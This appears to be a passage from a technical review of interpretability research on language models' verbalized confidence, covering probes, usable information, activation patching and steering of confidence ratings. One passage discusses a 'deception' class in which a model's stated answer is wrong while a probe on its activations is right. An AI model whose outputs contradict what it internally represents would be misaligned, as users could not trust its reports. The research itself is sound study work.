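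A probe's accuracy is an upper limit on the statement's accuracy only if the model also writes no reasoning between the probed position and the statement. Reasoning tokens produce new activations and, if the answer comes after them, can change which answer the model rates. With up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning, Qwen3 0.6B judged 90.2% of Villuri and colleagues' conclusions correctly, compared with 81% when the adjusted threshold was applied to its immediate response.

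Counting information this way has a more basic problem. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that two different prompts almost never give a transformer the same final vector at the last token. The proof assumes smooth components and exact arithmetic, but there were also no collisions in billions of comparisons on six real models. The vector therefore identifies the entire text, including the question and the answer. Given a fixed answer key, the question and answer determine whether the answer is correct, so H(C | A) is zero and the activations contain all the information about correctness. For Gemma 3 4B, which answered 57.2% of its trivia questions correctly, that is 0.985 bits per answer.

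The theorem also holds for a network with random weights, so in this sense correctness information is present in every model, even one that has learned nothing. Pimentel and colleagues similarly concluded that the representations in BERT, an earlier language model, hold exactly as much information about a word's grammar as the sentence does. The important question is therefore how easily one can extract it.

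### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turn ease of extraction into a quantity. They first fix a family V of permitted decoders, such as all linear probes. The usable information is the improvement in prediction that the best decoder in V gets from seeing A:

H_V(C | A) = lowest average of −log f(C | A) over all decoders f in V

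I_V(A → C) = H_V(C) − H_V(C | A)

H_V(C) is the lowest average loss a decoder can reach without seeing the activations, which it does by always predicting the overall accuracy. If V is the family of linear probes, H_V(C | A) is the lowest average loss a trained probe could reach, so every probing study already estimates this quantity. If V contains every possible function, the definition reduces to ordinary mutual information.

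Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with encryption. An encrypted message and its plain text carry the same Shannon information about an enemy's plans, but a reader without the key can use only the plain text. Decryption therefore creates usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that this does not violate the data-processing inequality, because processing adds no new information and only makes the existing information easier to use.

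Transformers can make information more usable from layer to layer. In the logic task, the prompt contains everything needed to judge the conclusion, but probes on the first few layers of Qwen3 0.6B scored at most 0.60. By layer 16, they reached 0.95. Usable information can also shrink. Kale found that confidence information was usually easiest to decode around layers 16 to 24, and that the probes' calibration often got worse in the final layers.

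The amount of usable information depends on the decoder. Suppose an answer is correct exactly when two features in the activations match, both on or both off, and all four combinations are equally common. Under log loss, the best linear probe gives every answer a 50% chance of being correct, so it recovers no usable information. A network with one hidden layer can predict correctness perfectly and recover the full bit. The model's own MLPs could do the same, so a failed linear probe doesn't prove that the model lacks the information. A deep classifier that succeeds, however, may be computing something that the model's remaining layers could never compute.

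Pimentel and colleagues recommend always using the most accurate probe, however complex, because it gives the tightest estimate of the mutual information. That is good advice for measuring what a representation contains. But a probe meant to show that a model could report its correctness should be no more powerful than the part of the network between the probed layer and the output.

The disagreement over the middle cases is about which functions belong in V. If V contains only the functions that the present weights compute, every failure of information to reach the rating counts as a capacity limitation. Almost none do if V also contains every function that a network of this shape could compute with other weights. A reasonable compromise, though a vague one, is to include the functions that the later layers could learn from a modest amount of training, since that can be tested by experiment.

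*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) gives strong evidence that models leave some information unused. It defines routing efficiency as the information in the output divided by the information in the activations, so any probe that carries more information than the output proves that some goes unused. In the paper's task, the prompt assigns a word to each of two keys, with filler text after each, and then asks for the first key's word. When Qwen2.5 3B gave the wrong word after 256 tokens of filler, a linear probe on its last layer recovered the right one 74% of the time, against about 2% by chance. With 1,024 tokens of filler, the model got 0 of 400 cases right, and repeating the correct assignment near the question raised this to 399.

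The right word is in the prompt, so the model certainly received it, and only the conversion into logits comes after the last layer. Karim and colleagues also distinguish choosing the wrong candidate word from not answering with a candidate word at all. In confidence studies, by contrast, the prompt doesn't state whether the model's answer to a trivia question is right, so the probe itself is the main evidence that the model has that information.

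### The probe has had training

Unlike a probe, a model usually hasn't been trained to match its stated confidence to its record of right and wrong answers. This difference in training alone may explain some of the probe's advantage.

Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this on two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They used yes-or-no questions from web searches (BoolQ), science exam questions (SciQ) and true-or-false claims (CREAK). They compared a *query*, which took the probability the model gave each possible answer, with a linear probe on the last layer, which classified question-answer pairs as correct or incorrect. The probe was more accurate in all six comparisons, but for GPT-J its lead ranged from 0.7 percentage points on BoolQ to more than 20 on CREAK.

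They then sorted the disagreements into three classes. In *confabulation*, the query is wrong with high confidence and the probe has low confidence. In *deception*, a term they use without implying intent, both have high confidence, but the query is wrong and the probe is right. In *heterogeneity*, queries are more accurate on some questions and probes on others.

Most disagreements were confabulation or heterogeneity, and Liu, Casper and colleagues attribute much of the probes' advantage to better calibration on uncertain answers. This advantage is hard to count for or against either explanation. Readout failure predicts that the model has internal doubt that never reaches its output. But a classifier trained on graded answers also learns how often the model is wrong, and it can assign suitably low confidence on that basis without detecting any doubt in the model.

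The "deception" class would support readout failure most directly, but it was common only on CREAK. Probes also made many confident errors there, and the queries were barely more accurate than chance, so the prompt may simply have been poor. Heterogeneity suggests that the probe doesn't capture everything the model contains. On SciQ, GPT-J's queries were 84.1% accurate and the probe 88.6%, but a weighted average of the two reached 90.5%, so the output must have carried some information that the linear probe missed.

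Liu, Casper and colleagues trained GPT2-XL on correct answers. Querying the trained model was more accurate than probing the original model by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but less accurate by 1.7 points on BoolQ. Once both the model and the probe had been trained, the probe no longer had a general advantage. However, the training could change the whole network, so it may have added new information rather than helped the model use information it already had.

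A probe trained on correctness labels can also learn about the questions rather than the model's internal correctness signal. Ghosh and colleagues therefore accepted a probe only if it beat both their text-only classifier and probes trained on shuffled labels. They also required a probe on the initial token embedding, which no layer had yet processed, to stay within 0.10 of chance. A probe that fails these checks supports neither explanation, though passing them doesn't distinguish readout failure from capacity limitation.

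### Tests that can separate the explanations

Changing activations along the pathway is the most direct test, because a signal that a probe can decode may not affect the rating. Kumaran and colleagues could decode both correctness and confidence at positions where steering had no effect. But the test can't distinguish the two explanations if a researcher computes the probe's score outside the network and then steers the rating to match, because the rating will improve under either one.

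Conflict cases are answers for which correctness and some rival signal disagree. One such signal is commitment, meaning whether the model will stand by its answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) argues that stated confidence mainly reflects commitment. A probe's score could reflect it too. *Not One Belief* trained a probe on a model's first answers, froze it, and followed its score after the user replied. In Qwen2.5 7B, the score moved with the answer that the model kept. A probe that tracked commitment would show the same pattern, so the cases that best separate commitment from correctness are those in which the model keeps a wrong answer or gives up a right one.

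One test for privileged knowledge compares a probe on a model's own activations with a probe on another model's. In the logic task, a probe on the activations of Phi-3.5, a Microsoft model, scored 0.990 on the same conclusions, higher than the probe on Qwen3 0.6B. This is unsurprising when the label is a fact about logic, but a similar result for a model's own errors would suggest that the probe detects hard questions. Even then, a model that represents a question as hard and still reports 95% confidence is leaving useful information out of its report. The test shows what kind of information the probe finds, but gives only indirect evidence of whether the model could report it.

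Fine-tuning comes closest to testing what the later layers could learn. Cacioli trained a second copy of the model with the confidence targets shuffled between questions, to rule out practice with the format as the explanation for any improvement. Freezing every layer up to the probed one would make the test more precise, because training could then change only how the model uses the signal. Even if training succeeds, a model trained to report the score from Xi and colleagues' probe may learn only to identify which questions it can answer, because that is mostly what the probe does.

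Comparing models of different sizes tests the explanations less directly, because internal signals and outputs both change with size. In the logic task, the difference between probe and margin fell from 0.076 in the 0.6B model to 0.010 at 4B and 0.008 at 8B, which looks like a readout problem that mostly disappears in larger models. But the 8B model was less accurate than the 4B model in ordinary replies (84.8% against 93.2%), largely because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither "yes" nor "no".

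| Test | Result expected from readout failure | Result expected from capacity limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Intervening on the pathway | Removing a distorting component, or restoring a signal lost on the way, makes ratings better at ranking right answers above wrong ones | Interventions move ratings up or down, but by similar amounts for right and wrong answers |
| Conflict cases | The probe follows correctness while the rating follows the rival signal | The probe also follows the rival signal, or falls to chance |
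| Other models' activations | The model's own activations predict its errors better than another model's do | Another model's activations, or the text alone, predict them equally well |
| Light fine-tuning with controls | A few examples bring ratings close to the probe's discrimination, including on new topics, and shuffled targets do not | Ratings improve slowly, mostly on familiar topics, and no further than a text-only classifier |
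| Scale | Probes already do well in small models, and the ratings lag behind or catch up later | Probes and ratings are both weak in small models and improve together |

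## How does a model arrive at a confidence rating?

Knowing which parts of the computation produce a rating helps locate where it might lose information about correctness. Kumaran and colleagues compared two hypotheses about when Gemma 3 27B assesses its answer. Under the *just-in-time* hypothesis, the model does so only when asked for a rating, by attending back to the question and answer at the final colon of the prompt, just before the rating. Under the *cached retrieval* hypothesis, the model assesses the answer while processing it, stores the assessment in the activations just after the answer, and retrieves it at the final colon.

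If the model computes its confidence only when asked for a rating, the rating and the output of a probe on the post-answer activations come from separate computations, so the probe can be more accurate even if no information is lost between them. If the model instead retrieves a stored assessment, information travels from one known position to another and could be lost or distorted on the way.

Gemma 3 27B is a good model for this purpose because its ratings vary. It answered 77.4% of 7,858 TriviaQA questions correctly and used both ends of the rating scale. Its ratings had an AUROC of 0.71 and an ECE of 0.12. The experiments focus on the post-answer position and the final colon (the rating position). The main control is the token directly after the post-answer position.

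### Interventions at single positions

Kumaran and colleagues first steered the model with their high- and low-confidence vectors. At the post-answer position, the vectors raised and lowered ratings as intended, most strongly at layers 21 to 25 of 62. At the rating position, the effect peaked at layers 30 to 35. Steering the control token had no effect. Both hypotheses predict an effect at the rating position, but if the model computed confidence only when asked for a rating, there should be no confidence signal to steer at the post-answer position.

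The assessment seems to form while the model processes the answer. Steering changed the ratings when applied at the answer's last token but not at its first. At the colon just before the answer, steering, patching and ablation all failed to change the ratings, and a probe predicted the later rating much less well from there. A general impression of the question's difficulty formed before the answer therefore doesn't explain the results.

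In the patching experiment, Kumaran and colleagues took 200 answers with high confidence ratings and replaced the answer tokens with averages from other questions. The ratings fell to the lowest category. Restoring the original activation at the post-answer position in layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the control token recovered none (−1.4%). One vector therefore holds enough information to restore part of the rating. Restoring the rating position in late layers recovered almost all of the lost confidence, as expected, because the model converts that vector directly into its output.

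Mean ablation tests more directly whether the model normally relies on the post-answer activation, which steering and patching don't show. Ablation disrupted the ratings, again most strongly around layer 25. The effect was only partial, so the rating also draws on other layers or positions.

Another possibility is that the post-answer position just stores the content of the answer, which the model evaluates later. Kumaran and colleagues tested this by swapping activations between questions, matching the questions and answers for length. They used 400 high-confidence trials and 400 low-confidence ones, repeating some of the latter because there were only 221. Inserting an activation from a low-confidence trial lowered a high rating, and the reverse swap raised a low one. Both shifts were larger than those from swaps between trials with similar ratings, and they peaked at layer 26. The activation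 therefore carries something that affects confidence even when the question and answer are different. This may not be an assessment of the answer, because if low-rated trials mostly involve obscure topics, the swap could instead transfer a general signal of unfamiliarity.

General damage to the network probably doesn't explain these results. At layer 25, steering, patching and ablation changed activations at the control token about as much as at the post-answer position, but only the changes at the post-answer position affected the ratings.

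### The route from answer to rating

Kumaran and colleagues traced how the information travels by blocking attention between chosen positions, twelve layers at a time. They used a short prompt that asks for a digit from 0 to 9 and has few tokens between the answer and the rating. When the rating position could not attend to the post-answer position, about 21% of ratings changed, with the peak at layers 30 to 36. Blocking its attention to either the control token or the whole question and answer changed about 10%. The model therefore doesn't seem to evaluate the answer directly at the rating position.

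Blocking attention from the post-answer position to the answer tokens changed about 20% of ratings, with the largest effect at layers 22 to 28. Information from the answer tokens therefore moves first to the post-answer position and then, some layers later, to the rating position.

This route explains only part of the rating. Most ratings stayed the same when the researchers blocked either step, and the difference from the control was only about eleven percentage points. With the longer ten-category prompt, blocking the direct link between the two positions had no effect, but preventing all later tokens from attending to the post-answer position changed 20% of ratings. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the information passes through some of the more than one hundred instruction tokens between the two positions.

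Another result with the long prompt is consistent with the model doing some of its evaluation after it is asked for a rating. Blocking all attention to the answer tokens changed 70% of ratings, compared with 40% when only the post-answer position could still attend to them. The post-answer position therefore carries much of the information about the answer, but direct attention from later tokens to the answer also affects the rating. Many of these later tokens belong to the rating instructions, so the model could do part of its evaluation there. The experiments are evidence against a fresh evaluation at the final colon, but not against one spread over the instructions.

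The experiments show that Gemma starts assessing an answer before it reads a request to rate it. They don't directly show that it does this whenever it answers an ordinary question, so it is also not quite accurate to say that the model computes confidence "during answer generation". Gemma reads its earlier answer in a new prompt. Reading a text produces the same activations as writing it, but only if everything before it is also the same, and the prompt in which Gemma first answered, unlike the new one, began with the confidence instructions. Ratings of the same answers under the two prompts correlated at 0.63.

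### Other models

When Gemma gave ratings from 0 to 100, interventions at the post-answer position again worked in earlier layers than those at the rating position. The same was true in Qwen2.5 7B, a smaller model with 28 layers, although steering had a weaker effect there.

The results were mixed for Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral that writes out its reasoning before answering. Restoring the post-answer activation recovered much of the confidence lost through corruption, and swaps shifted the ratings, mainly upwards, so the post-answer position holds information about the rating. But the rating does not depend on that position, since ablating it had no more effect than ablating the control token. Probes found that information about the coming rating built up over the written reasoning and peaked at its last token, so the rating position could probably get it from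 there instead.

### First-order and second-order confidence

Kumaran and colleagues also asked what the stored signal represents, using a distinction from research on human and animal decisions. In a *first-order* account, confidence is a readout of the signal that determined the decision. For example, a person judging which of two lights is brighter chooses the one with stronger sensory evidence, and the strength of that evidence also determines their confidence. In a *second-order* account, confidence comes from a separate evaluation that uses at least some other information.

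The two accounts differ in whether they allow a system to detect its own errors. If the signal that selected an answer is also the only basis for rating it, misleading evidence produces both a wrong answer and high confidence in it. A second-order system can choose an answer and then recognise that it is probably wrong. Its evaluation can still be biased. For example, people tend to favour an option once they have chosen it.

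For language models, Kumaran and colleagues take the first-order account to mean that stated confidence is a readout of the answer's token probabilities. They summarised the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens in six ways: the mean, minimum, maximum and variance, and the values for the first and last tokens. They then fitted regressions that predicted the stated rating from these summaries, with and without the post-answer activations:

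unique share of activations = R²(summaries and activations) − R²(summaries alone)

In regressions tested on held-out data, the six summaries together explained 10% of the variation in ratings (R²), and the activations at the best layer explained a further 38%. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model makes a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question, which would be a second-order process.

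The regressions show that ratings are not just a readout of these summaries, but the summaries use only the probabilities of the tokens the model chose. A rating based on how close a rival answer came to being chosen would still be first-order, because it would use the same signal as the decision, yet much of its variation would count towards the 38%. The regression also worked best at layer 40, about 15 layers after the layer where interventions at this position had the most effect, so some of what it picks up there may play no part in producing the rating.

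### Does the extra variation concern correctness?

A regression that predicts ratings shows what they depend on, but not how well they predict correctness. Mean log-probability predicted correctness slightly better than the stated ratings did, with an AUROC of 0.75 compared with 0.71. Besides log-probability, the ratings may depend on the familiarity of the topic or the type of answer. They could also reflect what the model will do next, since *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* finds that the post-answer activations already encode whether the model will later commit to its answer or abstain.

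However, at least some of the extra variation is probably related to correctness. Stated confidence and mean log-probability correlated at only 0.29. Suppose the ratings were related to correctness only through log-probability. If both signals are roughly normally distributed, an AUROC of 0.75 for log-probability and an accuracy of 77.4% imply a correlation of about 0.37 between log-probability and correctness. The ratings' correlation with correctness would then be 0.29 × 0.37 ≈ 0.11, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.57. Their actual AUROC was 0.71. This is only a rough estimate, because real ratings and log-probabilities are not normally distributed, but the difference is large. The two signals seem to contain partly different information about correctness, as a second-order account predicts.

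The advantage of log-probabilities over ratings also depends on how researchers measure the log-probabilities. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five models on four datasets. They kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed, and computed the answer's token probabilities after different preceding text. Token probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.757 after the prompt that had produced the answer, compared with 0.702 for stated confidence, but only 0.568 after the bare question. Kumaran and colleagues recorded log-probabilities while the model was generating its answers, which is the more favourable condition. If they had used the bare question, stated confidence might well have had the higher AUROC.

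### Evidence that ratings ignore the answer

Seo, Lim and Kim (2025) argue in *ADVICE* that a model's stated confidence is nearly independent of its answer, and that this is a main cause of overconfidence. Their conclusion seems to contradict the whole account of a stored assessment.

Their main test gives a model different answers to the same question and compares the resulting confidence ratings. For TriviaQA, they sampled up to 30 answers per question from the model itself, and for two multiple-choice datasets they used the four options. For each answer, they recorded the probabilities that the model assigned to the possible ratings. They then compared every pair of answers using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two distributions P and Q lie from their average M:

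JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M), where M = ½(P + Q)

The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and ln 2, about 0.69, for distributions that don't overlap. In Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, most pairs had a divergence close to zero, but some were much higher.

Many of these pairs should have low divergence even in a model with perfect judgement. A multiple-choice question with four options has six pairs, and in three of them both answers are wrong and should get the same low rating. Answers sampled for a trivia question often include several wordings of the same answer. Comparing only right answers with wrong ones would have been a stronger test.

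Seo and colleagues also measured attention using attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights of successive layers to estimate how much each part of the prompt contributes to a later position. The answer contributed less to the rating than the question did. A second method, based on gradients, also gave the answer's tokens little weight. But a low attention score doesn't mean that little information passes through. In Gemma 3 27B, the post-answer position appears to condense the answer into one vector, and a single vector can strongly affect the rating even if it receives little attention.

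The clearest evidence that some models don't base their confidence ratings on their answers comes from masking. When Seo and colleagues replaced the answer with meaningless padding tokens, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B still gave mostly high ratings.

### Training models to use the answer

Seo and colleagues then fine-tuned three models to make their ratings depend more on the answer. They started with 4,000 TriviaQA questions and kept those that the model answered correctly by default. For each one, they also sampled a wrong answer from the model. This left about 1,000 training examples for Gemma and Llama and 2,000 for Mistral. The training loss adds up four terms, three of which concern confidence:

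L_JSD = max(0, 0.6 − JSD(P_correct, P_wrong))

L_Margin = max(0, 1 − (μ_correct − μ_wrong))

L_Sum = |1 − (μ_correct + μ_wrong)|

For each answer, P is the distribution over ratings and μ is its mean on a scale from 0 to 1. L_JSD makes the distributions for the correct and incorrect answers differ, L_Margin makes the correct answer's rating higher, and L_Sum pushes the two means to add up to 1. The fourth term trains the model to keep producing correct answers.

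After training, ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.219 to 0.062 for Gemma, from 0.169 to 0.104 for Llama and from 0.328 to 0.145 for Mistral. Discrimination also improved, so training did more than lower confidence in general. The table shows AUROC before training, after ADVICE, and after ConfTuner, an earlier method that trains the model to minimise the Brier score of its ratings. ADVICE's training data did not include MMLU or LogiQA, a set of logical reasoning questions.

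| Model | TriviaQA: before / ADVICE / ConfTuner | MMLU: before / ADVICE / ConfTuner | LogiQA: before / ADVICE / ConfTuner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.527 / 0.774 / 0.827 | 0.501 / 0.659 / 0.757 | 0.509 / 0.578 / 0.714 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.562 / 0.770 / 0.663 | 0.508 / 0.692 / 0.582 | 0.505 / 0.579 / 0.544 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.516 / 0.747 / 0.803 | 0.515 / 0.627 / 0.708 | 0.521 / 0.593 / 0.631 |

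Training on about a thousand examples turned almost uninformative ratings into fairly useful ones on trivia, and part of the gain carried over to other subjects. The trained models also attended more to the answer and gave much lower ratings when padding replaced it. Seo and colleagues take this as evidence that the models had been overconfident because they ignored the answer.

The comparison with ConfTuner weakens that causal claim. ConfTuner's loss scores one rating at a time and never contrasts two answers to the same question, yet it gave Gemma and Mistral a higher AUROC than ADVICE did on all three datasets. ADVICE did better for Llama, but that comparison used a published ConfTuner model that Seo and colleagues had not trained on their own data. Making ratings depend on the answer can improve them, but these results don't show that the lack of this dependence is the main problem.

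It is also unclear what ADVICE teaches. In every training question, the right answer is one the model already gives by default, while the wrong answer comes from random sampling. A model could therefore lower the loss by learning to rate its usual answers high and unusual ones low. This would help on new questions, because models tend to be right more often when one answer is much more likely than the others, but the model wouldn't need to recognise when its usual answer is wrong.

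### Can both findings be right?

The masking results differ most sharply. Without a readable answer, Gemma 3 27B dropped to the lowest confidence category, while Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B stayed confident. The two studies corrupted the answer in different ways, but the models also behaved very differently to begin with. Before training, the ratings in Seo and colleagues' study had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.56. If a model rates nearly everything highly, its ratings will look independent of the answer in any test. Size alone can't explain the difference, because Qwen2.5 7B, with an AUROC of 0.65, also showed signs of a stored assessment. The prompt may matter as much, since Kumaran and colleagues asked for the rating separately and offered ten categories with defined probability ranges.

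A rating can also depend on the answer without depending much on whether the answer is correct. Zhao and colleagues took questions that Qwen2.5 3B had answered wrongly with high confidence, and replaced its answer with others before asking for a rating. In one example, the model had said that Henry Feilden was an architect. The replacements were the correct answer ("politician"), another wording of it, a plausible error ("priest") and an unrelated phrase ("board game"). They measured confidence as the average logit of high ratings minus that of low ratings. It fell by 8.50 for the correct answer, 7.71 for the plausible error and 8.68 for the unrelated phrase. Changing the answer changed the rating, but the correct answer lowered confidence about as much as the unrelated phrase did.

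Zhao and colleagues chose these atypical questions because substituting the truth lowered confidence, so they may have selected cases in which any substitution would lower it. They also found cases in which the truth raised confidence, largely through different components of the network.

Kim and Kang found a similar pattern without selecting cases in this way. They inserted answers into the model's reply and let it write only the probability. On average, the models gave the correct answer just 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong one, and they leaned towards their own wrong answers. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) reports that Qwen3 8B often endorses several competing answers to one question, giving them probabilities that add up to more than 1. This happened even on many questions it had answered correctly.

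The two accounts are therefore compatible if the stored assessment mostly reflects how familiar or plausible the answer seems, or whether it is the one the model would give. In Gemma 3 27B, the stored assessment does reach the rating, which is evidence against the simplest form of readout failure, in which no information about the answer reaches the rating. The assessment also carries some information about correctness, since the ratings reach an AUROC of 0.71. But the rating can depend on this assessment without using the best correctness signal available in the model.

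## Where does correctness information drop out?

A confidence rating can draw on a stored assessment of the answer and still miss better information elsewhere in the network. Miao and Ungar make the most direct case for this, arguing that a good estimate of the model's accuracy never reaches the rating. Zhao and colleagues study components nearer the output that raise ratings whether or not the answer is right. These components would distort any correctness information that reaches them.

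### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

Miao and Ungar tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, along with their base versions, which are trained only to predict text. They used three prompts. In the solve-only prompt, they asked only for an answer. In the rate-only prompt, they asked the model to rate from 0 to 100 how confident it was that it could solve the problem, and told it not to solve it. In the joint prompt, they asked for both. They recorded activations at the last token of each prompt, before the model had written anything.

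To measure accuracy, they sampled 50 answers to each question and calculated the share that were correct. They then trained a probe to predict accuracy from the solve-only activations, using ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights. In the base version of Qwen, the probe's output at layer 21 correlated with accuracy at 0.80. Its average scores for correct and incorrect answers were 1.88 standard deviations apart, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.91 if both sets of scores are normally distributed. They trained a second probe to predict stated confidence from the rate-only activations. On held-out questions, the probes explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy and 85% of the variation in stated confidence.

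Miao and Ungar compared the two probes' weight vectors by their cosine similarity:

cos(w₁, w₂) = w₁·w₂ / (|w₁| |w₂|)

The cosine similarity between the vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular, stayed below 0.04 at every layer. The paper concludes that the model represents its chance of being correct separately from the confidence it will state, and that this separation explains the miscalibration.

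The accuracy probe predicts how hard a question is for the model. It cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones to the same question, because all 50 answers follow the same prompt and so share one activation and one score. An estimate of difficulty would still be useful in a rating, but a model could have this information without having any about whether a particular answer is wrong.

### Does a low cosine mean independent signals?

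The reported cosine is about what two unrelated directions would give. Two random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular, and in d dimensions their cosine has a standard deviation of about 1/√d. The residual stream of Qwen2.5 7B has 3,584 dimensions, so the standard deviation is about 0.017, and the largest of 28 random cosines, one per layer, would typically be close to 0.04.

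Noise could also produce the low cosine between the two probes. A probe has thousands of weights and limited training data, so its weight vector depends partly on which questions were in the training set. Even two accuracy probes trained on different questions might have a low cosine, and Miao and Ungar don't report that comparison. They also trained their two probes on activations from different prompts, which could lower the cosine further.

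A more basic problem is that the cosine ignores how the activations vary. The probes' outputs are s₁ = w₁·h and s₂ = w₂·h, and their correlation is

corr(s₁, s₂) = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ × w₂ᵀΣw₂)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of h, which records how much each pair of numbers in h varies together. Perpendicular weight vectors guarantee uncorrelated outputs only if the numbers in h are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which is not true of real activations.

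Suppose h has two entries, x and y, each with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. If the accuracy probe reads x and the confidence probe reads y, the weight vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their cosine is 0. Yet the two probes' outputs have a correlation of 0.8, so stated confidence would follow estimated accuracy closely.

Miao and Ungar also use another kind of direction, the difference between the average activations of two groups, such as questions with high and low ratings. For normally distributed activations, this difference points along Σw, not w. In the same example, where the probes read x and y, the two differences point along (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1), which have a cosine of 0.98. If the confidence probe instead reads 0.8x − y, its output is uncorrelated with x, but the two difference directions have a cosine of −0.62.

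| What the two probes read | Cosine of weight vectors | Cosine of difference directions | Correlation of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| x and y | 0 | 0.98 | 0.8 |
| x and 0.8x − y | 0.62 | −0.62 | 0 |

Miao and Ungar address part of this objection in an appendix. From the same activations, they extracted ten directions that predict accuracy and ten that predict stated confidence, then compared the two subspaces in four ways. The average angle between the subspaces was 76.0° to 79.6°, depending on the layer, compared with 79.1° for random subspaces. The angle comparison extends the cosine result to more dimensions but still does not account for the covariance.

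Their canonical correlation analysis does answer the objection. It finds the combination of accuracy directions and the combination of confidence directions whose outputs correlate most strongly. With the top five directions for each, the highest correlation at any layer was 0.40, and at most layers it was between 0.23 and 0.36. The outputs are therefore only weakly related, unlike those in the first row of the table, but they aren't independent. In Gemma 3 27B, a correlation of about 0.37 between token probability and correctness was enough for an AUROC of 0.75.

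The other two analyses also point to mostly separate signals. The confidence probe kept 96 to 99% of its R² after Miao and Ungar removed the accuracy subspace, and the accuracy probe kept 72 to 96% after they removed the confidence subspace. Each subspace predicted little of the other's target. However, the accuracy directions uniquely explained only 17 to 28% of the variation in accuracy here, compared with 55% for the main probe. Either the simplified procedure lost information about accuracy, or these activations contained less of it.

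The two signals are therefore mostly separate, but this adds only limited support for readout failure. The confidence probe reproduces the ratings almost perfectly, so if the ratings barely track accuracy, the probe must also correlate weakly with an accuracy probe. The separation is largely the same gap seen in the model's behaviour, measured in its activations. It doesn't explain why later layers leave the accuracy signal out of the rating, since they could still read that signal even if its direction is perpendicular to the confidence direction.

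A more direct test would be to steer along the accuracy direction and see whether the rating changes. *Unsure but Certain* (2026) reports a similar experiment on LLaDA 8B, a diffusion language model, which fills in a whole passage over several steps instead of writing from left to right. Adding the direction found by a correctness probe changed how strongly the model endorsed its own answer to a maths problem, much more than random vectors of the same size did, but it didn't change accuracy. The correctness direction therefore affects a form of confidence in that model, although endorsing an answer is not the same as stating a percentage, and diffusion models may work differently from models that write left to right.

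### Solving and rating in one reply

The relationship between the two signals also depended on the prompt. Miao and Ungar computed difference directions for confidence (high ratings minus low) and for accuracy (high accuracy minus low). With the rate-only prompt, their cosine similarity started near zero and rose to +0.26 at layer 21. With the joint prompt, it was negative throughout and reached −0.63 at layer 15. Miao and Ungar call this the *reasoning contamination effect* and suggest that strong effort-related activity gets treated as engagement with the problem, which raises confidence on the hardest questions.

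"Reasoning" may be the wrong name for the cause, because the model hasn't written any reasoning when the activations are taken. They come from the end of the joint prompt, which tells the model to give its rating first and then solve the problem. The instruction to solve the problem may change the activations, but the solution itself can't have contaminated them.

A cosine of −0.63 also does not mean that the ratings ran opposite to accuracy, since the second row of the table has almost the same value with uncorrelated outputs. If the ratings opposed accuracy, their AUROC would be below 0.5, but Miao and Ungar report no AUROC for either prompt. In *LLM Microscope*, answering before rating made Gemma 2 9B's ratings less informative but Llama 3 8B's more informative, which suggests that combining the two tasks affects models differently.

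Cacioli looked for contamination in 409 answers from a model that writes out its reasoning. The model tended to state lower confidence when its reasoning was longer, with a rank correlation of −0.41, or −0.36 after controlling for question difficulty. Cacioli considers this consistent with reasoning contamination, but also with the simpler explanation that hard questions take more tokens and get lower confidence ratings. The simpler explanation fits better, because Miao and Ungar's explanation predicts inflated confidence on hard questions.

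### Steering ratings towards a probe's estimate

To test whether the confidence direction affects the rating, Miao and Ungar built a steering vector from eleven versions of the rate-only prompt. Ten versions added a note, such as an instruction to assume the answer was probably wrong or to trust the reasoning process. For each question, they averaged the activations that led to ratings above 75% and subtracted the average for ratings below 25%. They then averaged these differences over all questions.

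Comparing ratings of the same question removes the effect of difficulty, as intended. But when the activations come from the end of the prompt, only the note telling the model to be confident or cautious varies within a question. The vector therefore captures the difference between those two instructions and contains no information about which questions are hard.

Steering with this vector worked well in most cases. In the base version of Llama, the average rating on maths problems was 45% without steering, 18% with strong negative steering and 86% with strong positive steering. Vectors built from maths problems also moved ratings on general knowledge and trivia, although Qwen's ratings moved much less than the other models'. Vectors from the base models worked in the instruction-tuned versions too. They moved the average rating between 11% and 96% in Llama, but only between 83% and 95% in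 Mistral.

This transfer shows that the tuned models still have a direction for *expressing* high or low confidence. It doesn't show whether they kept their estimate of accuracy, because the vector doesn't contain one. Miao and Ungar, however, take the transfer as a sign that instruction tuning leaves the confidence signal intact and that overconfidence is a readout failure.

They then combined the probe and the steering vector in a two-stage repair. First, they used the probe to estimate the model's accuracy on a question and calibrated the estimate with a correction fitted to separate validation questions. Second, they chose the steering strength that should produce an average rating equal to the estimate, using a curve of average rating against steering strength that was also measured on validation questions. The model rated each question 50 times at that strength, and the average was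 its final rating.

On maths problems, the ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 in Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 in Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 in Qwen. The mean squared errors partly show how much of the gain is specific to individual questions. Miao and Ungar call these Brier scores, but they compare average ratings with average accuracy per question, so they are much lower than ordinary Brier scores. Moving every rating by the same amount can lower the mean squared error by at most ECE², which gives the lower limits in the last column.

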